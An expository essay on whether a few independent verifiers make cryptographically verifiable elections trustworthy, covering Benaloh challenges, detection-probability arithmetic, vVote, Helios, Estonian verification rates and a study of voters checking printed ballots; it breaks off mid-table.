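# Whether a few independent verifiers are enough for public trust in cryptographic checks

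## What a cryptographic check shows and who can run it

An election is end-to-end verifiable when voters and observers can check, without trusting the officials or the machines, that the announced result follows from the votes people meant to cast. The election authority provides cryptographic evidence by encrypting every vote and publishing the encrypted votes with mathematical proofs about them that anyone may examine. Cryptographers have worked on such schemes since the early 1980s, and a handful of American towns have used one in public elections. The designers do not expect most voters to examine anything. They claim that a few verifiers are enough. A verifier is any person or body that checks someone else's claim, and the prover is the party whose claim is checked, here the election authority. Whether a few verifiers are enough depends first on what each check can show and who can run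 it.

### One ballot and three checks

In November 2023, College Park, Maryland, ran its town election with ElectionGuard, a set of free tools that Microsoft began in 2018 and that vendors can build into their voting equipment. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works at the polling place. A voter feeds a marked paper ballot into a scanner, which displays the choices it has read, encrypts them and prints a receipt with a confirmation code. The code is a hash, a short string computed from the encrypted ballot so that any change to the ballot would produce a different string. The voter can then accept the ballot, which drops the paper into a bin, or cancel it and get the paper back.

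*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) defines end-to-end verifiability by three checks that a system must make possible: that votes are cast as intended, collected as cast, and tallied as collected.

Cast as intended is the awkward property to check, because the voter needs evidence that her encrypted ballot contains her choices but can't be allowed to decrypt it. If the authority gave her the means to do so, she could prove to a vote buyer how she had voted. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) explains that many of these systems are therefore "receipt-free", meaning that nobody can infer the chosen candidate from the receipt, even with the voter's help.

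The usual answer is the Benaloh challenge, which *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) describes in detail. The device encrypts the ballot and prints the result, or a hash of it, on the receipt before the voter indicates whether she will cast the ballot or challenge it. If she casts it, it goes to the count and stays encrypted. If she challenges it, the system reveals the random number used in the encryption, so any computer can encrypt her choices again and compare the result with the receipt. A mismatch shows that the device did not encrypt her choices correctly. The challenged ballot is no longer secret and cannot count, so she votes again, and she can challenge as many ballots as she likes. In Benaloh's design the receipt stays hidden behind a screen until she has chosen. Otherwise a vote buyer could order her to cast the ballot only if the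 printed value was odd, for example, and use that rule to catch her disobeying. In College Park a voter who cancelled her ballot could not test it on the spot; the authority opened such ballots later, in the published record.

Only the person who entered the choices can judge whether a challenged ballot, once opened, matches them, because nobody else knows what they were. An inspector or party observer can also test the device, but only with votes they make up and enter themselves. ElectionGuard's *Creating a Verifiable Election*, a guide for vendors, states that voters never see that the encryption of a cast ballot matches their selections, and that correctly encrypted challenged ballots are only indirect evidence about the cast ones. That inference holds only if the device could not predict which ballots would be challenged.

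Some designers prefer to have the voter check her real ballot. *An open engine for checking ballots*, by Kiniry and Zimmerman, explains that in VoteSecure, a set of components for voting by phone, the voter uses a second device to inspect the ballot she is about to cast. This gives her better evidence, but the 21 computer scientists who signed Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026) object that software on the second device could extract what a vote buyer needs to confirm how she voted.

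The second check, collected as cast, needs a bulletin board, a public list on which the authority posts every encrypted ballot. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) first considers simpler schemes that fail. If the authority posted each voter's name beside her vote, everyone could add up the votes, but nobody would have any privacy. If it posted pseudonyms instead, a dishonest authority might give the same one to two people likely to vote the same way. Both would then take a single posted vote for their own, and the other vote would be missing. Posting encrypted ballots keeps votes secret and still gives each voter something to look for. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes the board as an append-only log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. In practice, the board is often an ordinary web page.

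At home, the College Park voter looks up her confirmation code on the board. She can give her slip to a friend to check for her, but a stranger without the slip can't do it. If the code is there, her encrypted ballot is in the set that the authority will count. The check doesn't show her what the ballot contains or whether her neighbours' ballots are in the set, so she relies on her neighbours to check their own. She also assumes that everyone else sees the same page she does. ElectionGuard's whole design depends on this assumption, though anyone who finds two different records signed by the authority can immediately expose the authority.

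ElectionGuard can optionally compute each confirmation code partly from the previous code on the same device, so that altering one ballot breaks the chain of codes after it. Any later voter on that device who checks her own code can then expose the change. Without chaining, only the holder of the altered ballot's code could do so.

The authority still has to add up the votes without decrypting them one by one. It can do this because the encryption is homomorphic, which means that multiplying encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. Keeler and Smyth work through an example small enough to do by hand, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. One voter's 2 is encrypted as the pair (10, 12) and another's 1 as (20, 11). The first entries multiply to 200, which leaves 16, and the second entries to 132, which leaves 17. Whoever holds the key decrypts (16,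 17) and gets 3, without decrypting either vote. ElectionGuard does the same with a 4,096-bit prime number in place of 23, and with a separate encrypted 0 or 1 for every option on the ballot.

If a sealed entry could be 500, a single ballot could add 500 votes to a candidate's total. Each ballot therefore carries zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They show that every entry is a 0 or a 1 and that the entries in a contest add up to the permitted number of choices, without revealing which entry is the 1. Another proof shows that the published totals are the correct decryption of the sealed sums.

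Anyone can run this third check on a laptop, without a secret key or the authority's permission. If it passes, the totals follow from the ballots on the board. Those ballots may still not reflect what voters wanted, if the devices encrypted the wrong choices. They may also come from people who had no right to vote or who do not exist. With ElectionGuard, an observer can confirm how many ballots went into the tally but not where they came from, and she has to compare that number with a list of who voted. If the authority keeps the list private, it is very hard to rule out that insiders added ballots.

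All three checks examine data that the election produced, but the machines that produced it could be running any software. Attestation, which is common in computing outside elections, provides evidence about the machine itself. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running. If the signature is valid, and nobody has stolen the signing key or tampered with the chip, a verifier learns which program was loaded, but not whether that program does what its owner claims.

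### Individual checks, universal checks, and the people who hold the keys

Researchers have long sorted these checks into two kinds, individual and universal. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) credits the distinction to the cryptographers Kazue Sako and Joe Kilian. Only one person can make an individual check, as when a voter tests or looks up her own ballot. The friend with the slip is acting on her behalf. A universal check uses published data, anyone can run it, and its result holds for everyone. In most designs, the first two steps are checked individually and the tally is checked universally.

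The number of verifiers an election needs depends a good deal on whether the check is universal or individual. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) points out that any observer can verify the whole election alone with a universal check. If one competent person does so and finds the tally wrong, it is wrong for all 1,468 people who voted in College Park. An individual check covers only one ballot, so a thousand voters who look up their codes have checked a thousand ballots and can only draw conclusions about the rest by sampling. The argument for a few random checks is mainly about individual checks.

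Verifiers are easy to confuse with trustees, whom ElectionGuard calls guardians. Trustees protect secrecy and decrypt the totals at the end, and each holds part of the secret key. In Keeler and Smyth's example, five trustees share the key and any three can decrypt, so two corrupt ones learn nothing by themselves. A verifier holds no secret and can only expose faults. The accuracy of the result does not depend on the trustees' honesty, since according to Benaloh and colleagues in the ElectionGuard paper, all the guardians and the administrator could not fake the evidence for a tally even if they conspired.

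In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main scholarly society for cryptography, held an election for its officers using a system that needed all three trustees to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his key. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's admission that it had no technical means left of obtaining the outcome. The association annulled the vote and planned a new one in which only two of the three trustees would be needed. More verifiers would not have helped, because the ballots were already public and could not be decrypted without the lost key.

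### The argument in six premises

Benaloh argued for a few random checks when he set out the challenge. If voters and observers verify only 1% of ballots, he wrote, tampered devices are very unlikely to alter more than a few hundred without someone noticing, which could matter in a small town but hardly in an election with 100 million ballots. In *What is ElectionGuard?* (2020), Microsoft told the public that if 1% of voters checked, tampering with more than 100 votes in 100 million would be almost impossible. That claim is stronger than the arithmetic allows, but it relies on the same reasoning, which needs six premises.

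1. Fraud that matters touches many items (in an election, many ballots).
2. Verifiers check some of the items, and the cheater cannot predict which.
3. A check of a false item shows the fault.
4. The verifier who finds the fault reports it and can prove it.
5. The verifiers do not all fail together, and they do not collude.
6. The public learns the result of the checks and believes it.

The mathematics rests on the first two premises, since a short formula gives the chance of detection from the number of false items and the share checked. How many items count as "many" depends on the margin of victory. The second premise is more fragile than it looks. Benaloh insists that the encrypting device must have no information about who is using it, and he worries that a poll worker could have two kinds of ballot card and use one to mark voters who seem unlikely to check. Well-meaning officials can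 also undermine this premise. Some organisations that adopted ElectionGuard wanted voters to announce in advance that they intended to challenge a ballot, which would allow a compromised device to encrypt those ballots correctly and cheat on the rest.

For the tally, the third premise depends almost entirely on the mathematics, provided the verification software tests everything it should. For a challenged ballot, it also depends on the voter remembering what she chose and noticing that the screen shows something else.

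The two kinds of check differ much more in what the person checking can prove. Benaloh and colleagues argue in their 2014 pamphlet that a verifier who only asserts that a tally is wrong can be ignored, but one who produces an error specific enough for others to confirm can overturn the result alone. A voter who says the machine encrypted the wrong name may have no evidence of what she pressed except her word. Princeton CITP's signatories think this defect is fatal to internet voting.

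As for the fifth premise, a hundred verifiers who all run the same program from the election authority may provide no more assurance than one, and perhaps less if the authority is cheating. Under the 2014 pamphlet's definition, a system is end-to-end verifiable only if verifiers can freely choose their verification software.

Under the heading "From Verifiable to Verified", Bernhard and colleagues list conditions close to premises 2, 3 and 4: enough voters and observers must check diligently, the checks must be extensive and unpredictable, and people must report failures to authorities who then act. They treat belief separately, remarking at the start of their paper that the outcome must be correct and the electorate must also be convinced that it is.

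### Two meanings of "suffice"

Premises 1 to 5 concern detection. If they hold, a fraud large enough to matter will very probably come to light, even if no voter has ever heard of encryption. Premise 6 concerns the electorate's trust. Either can hold without the other, since the public may accept a result that nobody checked or reject one that verifiers have checked thoroughly. Election researchers make a related distinction between contestable systems, in which a wrong outcome can always produce public evidence of trouble, and defensible systems, in which the authority can show that a correct outcome is correct.

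So the statement that a few verifiers are enough can mean that they are enough to make the detection probability high, or that they are enough for the public to believe the result. Many advocates want the second. *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Haney, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as a proposed way to raise voters' confidence by giving them direct evidence. But a voter who runs no check doesn't have direct evidence, only someone's word that a check passed.

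The 2014 pamphlet answers that a voter may rely on verifiers of her own choosing, such as a candidate she supports or a newspaper she reads. This is reasonable, but it means that trust and detection require different numbers of verifiers. The number needed for detection depends on how many ballots a cheat must alter and how many of those someone checks, while the number needed for trust depends on how many groups of voters will not take each other's word. Suppose one university team runs the universal check in College Park and finds the tally correct. If the losing candidate's supporters distrust the university, a second team from the same department will do little to persuade them. An engineer sent by their own candidate might persuade them, even if she only repeats the first team's work.

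## The chance that a few random checks catch large-scale fraud

Suppose a cheater alters k ballots in an election where a share p of the voters check their own. The cheater may be the election authority or someone who has broken into its computers, and p is the verification rate. An altered ballot escapes if its owner doesn't check, which has probability 1 − p. If the cheater has no idea who will check, the chance that all k ballots escape is

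(1 − p)^k

and the detection probability is one minus that. With 1% of voters checking, a single altered ballot escapes 99 times in 100. Three hundred altered ballots all escape about 5 times in 100.

Multiplying the probabilities treats each ballot as an independent draw, which is only approximately right. Culnane, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *vVote*, a technical report on a voting system for the Australian state of Victoria, derive the formula from sampling without replacement. If voters check S of the N ballots, the first altered ballot goes unchecked with probability (N − S)/N. That leaves one fewer unchecked ballot, so the second goes unchecked with probability (N − S − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all k altered ballots. Each fraction is a little smaller than the last, so the formula, which uses the first one every time, slightly overstates the cheater's chance of avoiding detection.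 The error is tiny when k is a small part of N.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and e^(−3) is just under 0.05, so the detection probability reaches 95% when kp is about 3. This rule slightly overestimates the kp needed when k is small, as the exact rates from Culnane and colleagues show.

| Altered ballots | Verification rate for 95% detection | Verification rate for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
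| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

By this rule, Benaloh was right that checks on 1% of ballots would probably expose a few hundred altered ones, since the checks would include an average of 3 out of 300. Microsoft's figure of 100 votes was too low, because the checks would miss all 100 altered ballots 37% of the time.

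The formula holds even if voters don't choose at random whether to check, as long as the cheater's choice of ballots is independent of which ones are checked. The second premise of the argument therefore requires only that the checks be unpredictable, which is a weaker condition than random sampling. But it is hard to know whether checks are unpredictable when voters decide for themselves.

### Why the margin matters and the electorate does not

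The number of voters affects the chance of detection only through the checking rate p. If 1% of voters check, a cheater who alters 300 ballots runs the same risk of being caught in a city as in a whole country. The margin of victory also matters, because it determines how many ballots the cheater must alter. Each vote switched from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so the cheater must switch just over half the margin to change the result.

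About 4% of Estonian internet voters check their ballots. At a slightly lower verification rate of 3.43%, a cheater who switches 1,000 ballots to overturn a margin of 1,999 votes has about a 7 in 10^16 chance of going undetected. In a club or village election with a margin of 15 votes, the cheater needs to switch only 8 ballots, and the chance of going undetected at the same verification rate is about 76%. The chance of detection reaches 95% at 86 switched ballots, so it is below 95% for any result closer than about 170 votes.

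The same algebra gives the number of verifiers needed. If the margin is a fraction m of N votes, the cheater must alter about mN/2 of them, and S verifiers give a checking rate of S/N. The product of the two is mS/2, which reaches 3 when S is 6/m. A 10% margin therefore requires about 60 verifiers and a 1% margin about 600, however many people voted. In an election with 10 million votes, 600 verifiers are 0.006% of the voters. This is the strongest argument that a few verifiers are enough. It fails in a village of 200 voters, where a 1% margin is two votes and there aren't 600 voters to do the checking.

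### The 95% claim in Victoria

Victoria used the vVote system in its state election of November 2014, mainly for voters who had disabilities, needed another language or were in London. According to Burton, Culnane and Schneider (2018), in *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice*, the system took 1,121 votes, 973 of them in London. Each voter received a printed list of candidates in a random order, ranked the candidates on a tablet, and got a receipt with the rankings in the same order but without the names. After comparing the two sheets, the voter shredded the list so that the receipt would not reveal the vote. The voter took the receipt home and could later look it up on the bulletin board.

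The server logs contain around 150 lookups, equal to 13.4% of the votes. In Prahran, the closest district, the winner led by 41 votes, so a cheater would have had to switch 21 to change the result. The chance that none of the 21 would be checked is 0.866^21, or 0.049, and on that basis Burton and colleagues claim 95% confidence that nobody changed the outcome by tampering with the board. Any rate below 13.3% would have given less than 95% confidence. In the district of Bentleigh, where the margin in 2010 was 522 votes, a rate of just over 1% would have been enough.

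The claim covers only one of the stages at which a cheater could have acted. Culnane and colleagues note that votes pass through several stages, each with its own verification rate, and that a cheater does best to make every change at the stage with the lowest rate. The formula should therefore use that rate. In vVote, a voter was entitled to have a candidate list opened before using it, to confirm that the printed order matched the encrypted one. A misprinted list would have passed both the comparison in the booth and the lookup at home. But the electoral commission didn't tell voters about the check for fear of confusing them, so few can have used it. By the standard in the designers' report, votes from a polling place where nobody mentions this check have no supporting evidence.

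There were also very few electronic votes. The average across the 88 districts was fewer than 13, so Prahran, if typical, did not have 21 to alter. In many districts the authorities could not publish the electronic votes without endangering secrecy, so those votes could not be verified. The election showed that the system could run and that some voters would look up their receipts, but it had too few electronic votes to test the argument about large-scale fraud.

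It is also easy to misread "95% confidence". It means that if someone had altered 21 votes on the board, a lookup would have exposed it 95 times in 100. The probability that the election was clean is a different number, and it depends on how likely fraud was beforehand. Culnane and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' theorem. If q is the prior probability that someone altered k ballots, and no check fails, the probability becomes

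q(1 − p)^k / [q(1 − p)^k + 1 − q].

Suppose fraud would affect 100 ballots and 3% of voters check theirs. If every check passes, a voter's suspicion of fraud should fall from 5% to about 0.2%, or from 50% to 4.5%. A voter who was 99% sure of fraud should still be about 82% sure. Voters can therefore reason correctly from the same checks and still disagree about whether fraud occurred.

### Risk-limiting audits

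Where there are paper ballots, officials can draw the sample themselves. In a risk-limiting audit, they pick ballots at random, and people read each one and compare it with the machine count. The audit stops when the sample gives convincing evidence that the reported winner won. Otherwise, officials continue until they have counted every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the election. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Like the 95% in Victoria, the risk limit is a probability calculated on the assumption that something is wrong.

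At a risk limit of 5%, an efficient audit of an accurate count needs to check about 7 divided by the margin ballots, which is 70 for a margin of 10% and 700 for a margin of 1%. This is close to the 6/m above, for the same reason. The size of the contest makes little difference, so with 10 million ballots and a 1% margin, the audit checks only about one ballot in 14,000. The margin used is the diluted margin, which is the winner's lead divided by all the ballots cast, including blank and invalid ones. If a candidate leads by 900 votes among 9,000 valid ones but 1,000 other ballots are blank, the diluted margin is 9% instead of 10%, and the sample grows from 70 ballots to about 78.

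Audits of this kind improve on voters' own checks because the cheater can't predict the sample, and because they can correct a wrong result without a new election. But they can only confirm that the machines counted the paper correctly. If a touchscreen machine printed the wrong name and the voter didn't notice, the auditors will count the wrong name. Appel and colleagues therefore want voters to mark their ballots by hand if they can use a pen. An internet election leaves no paper to sample, so its verifiability depends on whatever checks the voters make.

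### Cheaters who can guess who checks

If a cheater can identify some ballots that nobody will check, she alters those first. If she knows that K of the k ballots she alters will go unchecked, the exponent in the formula falls from k to k − K. When K equals k, she runs no risk, however many other voters check.

*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* includes a worst case of this sort. Candidate A has beaten candidate B by 51% to 49% among 10 million voters, and an attacker has used malicious software on people's phones and computers to identify 100,000 votes for A whose owners almost certainly won't check them. In the model, he switches 200,000 votes, so he has to pick the other 100,000 blindly from the 5 million remaining votes for A. Each careful verifier among those 5 million voters then has a 2% chance of finding her vote altered, and about 150 such verifiers would catch him 95%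 of the time.

But switching 200,000 votes gives B a 51% to 49% victory, which is more than the attacker needs. With 100,001 switched votes, B wins by two, and all but one of the alterations are safe. The verifiers would be nearly useless against this version of the attack. The paper-ballot audit that the scheme also requires would stop it, because a reported margin of two votes would require counting nearly every ballot by hand.

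In Estonia, a cheater seems able to learn very little about voters' habits. Zhang, Li and Willemson (2021), in *UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System*, used voting records from three elections. Estonians can vote online more than once, and only the last vote counts. About 94% vote once and never check. Others vote again, also without checking, so a cheater who alters every new vote as it comes in raises her chance of escaping detection from about 94% to about 96% per voter. At 96%, she would go undetected 1.7% of the time after altering 100 votes and 0.03% of the time after altering 200. In the model, the cheater sees only each voter's sequence of votes and checks. A cheater who also knew voters' ages or what phones they used might better guess who will check.

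### Helios and the cryptologists' elections

Evidence that an attacker can exploit voters' habits comes from Helios, a web-based voting system in which the voter's own computer encrypts the ballot. A Helios voter can make as many Benaloh challenges as she likes before casting, and look for her ballot on the bulletin board afterwards. In *Ceremonies for End-to-End Verifiable Elections*, Kiayias, Zacharias and Zhang (2017) treated voters as part of the system and studied which habits make it safe. The attacker in their model controls the authority, the trustees and every voter's computer, but not the separate device on which a voter runs her checks. He knows how common each habit is but not which voters have it, and he can see how many challenges a voter has made so far.

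Kiayias and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for electorates with either of two weaknesses, which let an attacker make a large change to the tally with a good chance that it goes unnoticed. The first weakness is that voters tend to stop after the same number of challenges. If most challenge once and then cast, the attacker can encrypt the first ballot honestly and cheat on the second. The second is that the number of challenges predicts which voters will skip the bulletin board. The attacker can then wait until voting is over and replace those voters' ballots on the board. The possibility theorem shows that a large change will very probably be detected if the electorate has neither weakness, meaning that voters are unlikely to stop at any particular number of challenges and most belong to groups that usually look at the board. If half the voters who catch a bad encryption complain,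 the two theorems together cover roughly all electorates.

They then looked for these weaknesses in real voters. At the University of Athens, 49 computer science students used Helios to vote on how to spend 10,000 euros on their department, after a lecture that stressed the importance of checking. Twenty cast their ballots without a challenge, 27 challenged once, and two challenged twice. Of the 29 who checked, 27 therefore cast their next ballot without challenging it. If an attacker cheated only on ballots that followed a challenge, each altered ballot would have about a 7% chance of being challenged. Among 500 voters with the same habits, the attacker could alter 25 ballots, or 5% of the total, with about a 17% chance of provoking no complaint.

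The other group was the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which elects its directors with Helios. Its board invited members to fill in a short questionnaire about their last vote, and 35 did. Eight of them (23%) had looked up their ballots on the bulletin board, but only two of the 24 who had made no challenge (about 8%) had looked up theirs. The attacker can see who makes no challenge, so he alters only those voters' ballots, which lowers the verification rate he faces from 23% to 8%. If he alters 16 ballots, his chance of going undetected rises from under 2% to about 25%.

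Kiayias and colleagues present the result as the share of the tally that an attacker could change.

| Voters | Share he can change with a 25% chance of escape | Share he can change with a 5% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.92% | 34.42% |
| 500 | 3.18% | 6.87% |
| 1,000 | 1.59% | 3.42% |
| 2,500 | 0.64% | 1.37% |
| 5,000 | 0.31% | 0.68% |

The percentages shrink down each column, but the number of ballots stays the same, at about 16 in the first column of results and 34 in the second. Sixteen altered ballots could matter in an election as small as the IACR's. Kiayias and colleagues studied nine of its board elections between 2006 and 2015, some held before the association adopted Helios. For each, they calculated the chance that an attacker could have replaced the lowest-placed winner with the highest-placed loser unnoticed. It ranged from 0.5% in 2012, when the two were 11.6%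 apart, to 92% in 2008, when they were one vote apart. In 2013, with 637 voters and a gap of 3%, it was 19%. These figures assume one altered ballot for every vote of the gap. But switching a ballot from the winner to the loser closes the gap by two votes, so an attacker could often have altered about half as many ballots and had a better chance of success than these figures show.

Kiayias and colleagues call their findings negative and conclude that even cryptographers don't check enough to ensure a correct tally. That is fair for elections with a few hundred voters. But if 100,000 people with the same habits voted and the margin was 1%, an attacker would have to alter 500 ballots to change the result, and at a verification rate of 8% his chance of escaping detection would be less than one in 10^18. Even if the attacker can partly predict who will check, fraud in a large election is still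 likely to be caught as long as the voters he targets check now and then. If he can find a big enough group who never check, the size of the election doesn't help. The rate to use in the formula is therefore the lowest one in any group that the attacker can recognise and that is large enough to supply the ballots he needs.

That 8% is uncertain because the 35 members volunteered for a survey about checking, so they may check more than their colleagues, and because only two of the 24 looked at the board. If one had looked, 16 altered ballots would escape detection half the time. If four had, the ballots would escape about 5% of the time. The theorems don't depend on the survey, but the percentages in the table are only rough estimates.

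### Several voters and one record

Checks are also less effective if several voters are checking the same record, as might happen if a dishonest authority gives them duplicate pseudonyms. The formula assumes that each successful check confirms a different ballot. If three voters share one receipt, their three checks confirm only one vote, and the cheater can add two votes of her own without changing the total. Even if everyone checks, every check passes, and the fraud goes unnoticed unless the voters compare receipts with each other.

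The cheater must predict which voters will make the same choices. In vVote she would have to issue the duplicate before the second voter had chosen, and if that voter then chose differently, the receipt would not match the board. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* estimates how many votes she could steal by guessing in a scheme that lists each vote beside a random 12-digit number. Among 10 million voters, about 50 pairs would share a number by chance, give or take about 7. Someone who rigged the random numbers and guessed votes correctly 90% of the time would expose one duplicate for every nine votes she stole, so she could steal about 180 before the extra duplicates began to look suspicious. The usual defence is to give every voter a unique identifier. Kiayias and colleagues had to add these identifiers to Helios, along with an honest official to hand them out, before they could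 prove a positive result about its security.

### Choosing by lot what to check

To prevent checks from being predictable, the items to check can be chosen at random after the prover has committed to all of them. Culnane and colleagues recommend selecting printed ballots for testing in a public draw, with dice or lottery balls, in front of officials and observers. Voters could still request tests themselves, and "mystery shoppers" could request more at polling places where few voters did. A draw before printing would be worthless, because a cheater could print only the selected ballots correctly.

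Computers can also make this kind of random draw. In vVote, a series of servers shuffled the encrypted votes before decryption, and each had to reveal a random part of its shuffle. The servers chose that part jointly, so no single server could control the choice. In the best attack known at the time, each altered vote had a 25% chance of being detected, so a cheater who altered 11 votes would escape detection about 4% of the time. Voters didn't have to check anything for this to work. The same arithmetic applies when an inspector picks AI chips at random from a declared stock.

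Voters could in principle supply the randomness themselves. An earlier proof that Helios is verifiable assumed that each voter flips coins to decide whether to challenge again. Kiayias and colleagues think real people shouldn't be expected to do this, but they calculated what it would achieve. If 250,000 voters each tossed a fair coin before every possible challenge, up to a maximum of eight, a change of about 1.5% of the tally would have at least a 99% chance of being detected. That guarantee holds only if the authority stops the election once about 175 voters have complained.

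Drawing lots works best for things that officials or observers can examine without the voter, such as paper ballots, unused ballot forms and shuffles. For lookups, an authority could draw names from the list of people who voted and ask them to find their receipts on the board, but this would work only if they had kept the receipts and were willing to check. Lots are least useful for checking that a device recorded a voter's choice correctly, because only the voter can judge that. Officials can run tests at random times on election day, but Appel and colleagues consider the number of tests needed for ballot-marking machines prohibitive. The verification rate for that check therefore depends on how many voters choose to do it.

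## How many voters check, and how well

Estonia lets people vote online, and since 2013 it has counted how many of them verify their votes. It introduced the check because, during the 2011 parliamentary election, a student wrote malware that could change a vote on the voter's computer without the voter noticing. As Heiberg and Willemson explain in *Verifiable Internet Voting in Estonia*, the computer displays a QR code once the vote is in, and the voter scans it with a phone. The code contains the random number used to encrypt the vote and a reference that lets the phone fetch the encrypted vote from the server. The phone encrypts each candidate on the list with that number until one result matches the encrypted vote, then displays that candidate. In 2014 voters had an hour to do this.

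The phone makes the comparison, so the server can record that someone fetched a vote but not whether the voter read the name on the screen. According to Heiberg and Willemson, voters verified 3.43% of online votes in 2013 and 4.04% in 2014. *Does Vote Verification Work* (Solvak, 2020), a chapter of the conference volume *Electronic Voting*, gives the rate up to 2019, and *I-voting* (2025), by the state's Information System Authority (RIA), gives it for 2024. The table below also includes the receipts in Victoria, the survey of cryptologists, and a study described in Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, in which observers watched voters handle their printed ballots at a polling place in Gatlinburg, Tennessee.

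| Election | What counted as a check | Share who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, local, 2013 | Fetching the online vote with a phone | 3.4% |
| Estonia, European, 2014 | Same | 4.0% |
| Estonia, parliamentary, 2015 | Same | 4.3% |
| Estonia, local, 2017 | Same | 4.0% |
| Estonia, parliamentary, 2019 (253,572 votes) | Same | 5.3% |
| Estonia, European, 2019 | Same | 4.1% |
| Estonia, European, 2024 | Same | nearly 10% |
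| Victoria, state, 2014 (1,121 votes) | Looking up a receipt on the bulletin board | 13.4% |
| IACR, board (35 members surveyed) | Saying they had looked up their ballot | 23% |
| Gatlinburg, primary, 2018 (87 voters) | Looking at the printed ballot | 53% |

A smaller share of voters check when checking takes more effort. Voters in Gatlinburg already had the paper in their hands, while Estonian voters need a second device and an app.

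The Estonian verification rate stayed between 3% and 6% for six elections, then roughly doubled by 2024. RIA calls the 2024 rate the highest so far but doesn't explain it. If every check of an altered vote led to a report, a cheater would have had a 95% chance of being detected after altering 72 votes in the 2019 European election, and after altering about 29 in 2024. Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025) reports 270,818 online votes in the October 2025 local elections, but its key figures don't include how many were verified. That number would be about 27,000 at the 2024 rate and about 11,000 at the older rate of 4%.

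### Who checks in Estonia

Solvak examined the anonymised logs of the 2019 parliamentary election. Women were 55% of online voters, but men were 61% of those who verified their votes. About 7% of men verified, compared with just under 4% of women. The rate was 8–10% among men aged 18 to 45 and fell sharply among older men. Linux users verified 21% of their votes, Mac users 8.5% and Windows users 4.8%. People who identified themselves with a mobile phone verified twice as often as those who used an ID card, probably because they were already holding the phone. The rate also rose after eight in the evening and peaked at about three in the morning.

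Solvak concludes from this profile that verifiers know more about computers and so are more aware of the risks. That is plausible, although the logs don't show what voters were worried about. He also finds little sign that people mainly use the check to catch their own slips, such as clicking on the wrong candidate. If they did, they would vote again at once from the same computer. But few people voted again at all, and those who had verified were slower to do so than those who hadn't. They were also more likely to have changed their internet connection, computer or means of identification in between. People voting from abroad checked more often too, perhaps because they trusted a hotel's network less than their own.

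A cheater who knows something about each voter can exploit these differences. If she alters 100 votes at random, the chance that nobody checks any of them is about 0.4% at the overall rate of 5.3%. If she alters only women's votes, it is about 2%. Malware could easily avoid computers running Linux, but even targeting only Windows users would gain her little, because they cast nine votes in ten and so check at close to the average rate. These tactics would not hide a large fraud. Even at the women's rate, the chance that 300 altered votes would all go unchecked is only about 1 in 100,000.

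### Looking, noticing and reporting

An altered ballot comes to light only if the voter looks at it, notices the change and tells someone. The Estonian logs show how many voters look, but to measure how many notice and report a change, researchers have to alter ballots themselves, which they can't do in a real election.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) at the University of Michigan did this with ballot-marking devices. The voter makes her choices on a touchscreen, and the device prints a paper ballot, which she puts through a scanner. The device uses no cryptography, but the voter's task is much the same as in a Benaloh challenge.

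The researchers modified old voting machines to print ballots and set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, one of which is a polling place in real elections. They told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. Each participant voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot. The on-screen summary was accurate, but the software altered one randomly chosen race on every printout. In most of the experiments, the software could switch the vote to another candidate, remove it, or add one where the voter had left a blank. An observer noted who examined the printout for at least two seconds. Staff recorded who complained to a poll worker, and participants reported in a survey afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd.

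Ninety-one of the participants received no special encouragement to check. Of these, 36 (40%) looked at the printout, seven correctly identified the altered race in the survey, and six (6.6%) told a poll worker. Most of those who looked missed the change. Because only six people told a poll worker, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

Across the experiments with reliable timing data, people who noticed the change took an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for the others. People were also more likely to notice changes to prominent races. Among those given no special encouragement, five of 37 noticed when the software altered one of the first five races, which included governor and US senator, and two of 54 noticed when it altered one of the other eight. An attacker targeting a county office would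 therefore be noticed by fewer voters than one targeting the governorship, but two people are too few to estimate how many fewer.

In the survey, 44 of the 241 participants mentioned a discrepancy, and five of them thought it might have been their own mistake. One couldn't remember voting for a member of Congress but supposed they might have. Three participants said that in a real election they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong printout. Others misunderstood which record counted. When a poll worker asked about checking the ballot, one of them answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

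Nothing was at stake in this election and the ballot was months out of date, so real voters might look more carefully. On the other hand, the participants were much better educated than the average American voter, and most said they had voted in the 2018 election. Across all the experiments, people who said they had voted before noticed the change 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not.

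### Reminders and lists of candidates

The other 150 participants were each encouraged to verify their ballots. Some saw a sign above the scanner, and others heard a reminder from a poll worker, either on arrival or after the ballot had printed. Two groups also carried a list of candidates to vote for.

| Encouragement | People | Looked | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
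| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder on arrival | 30 | 47% | 7% |
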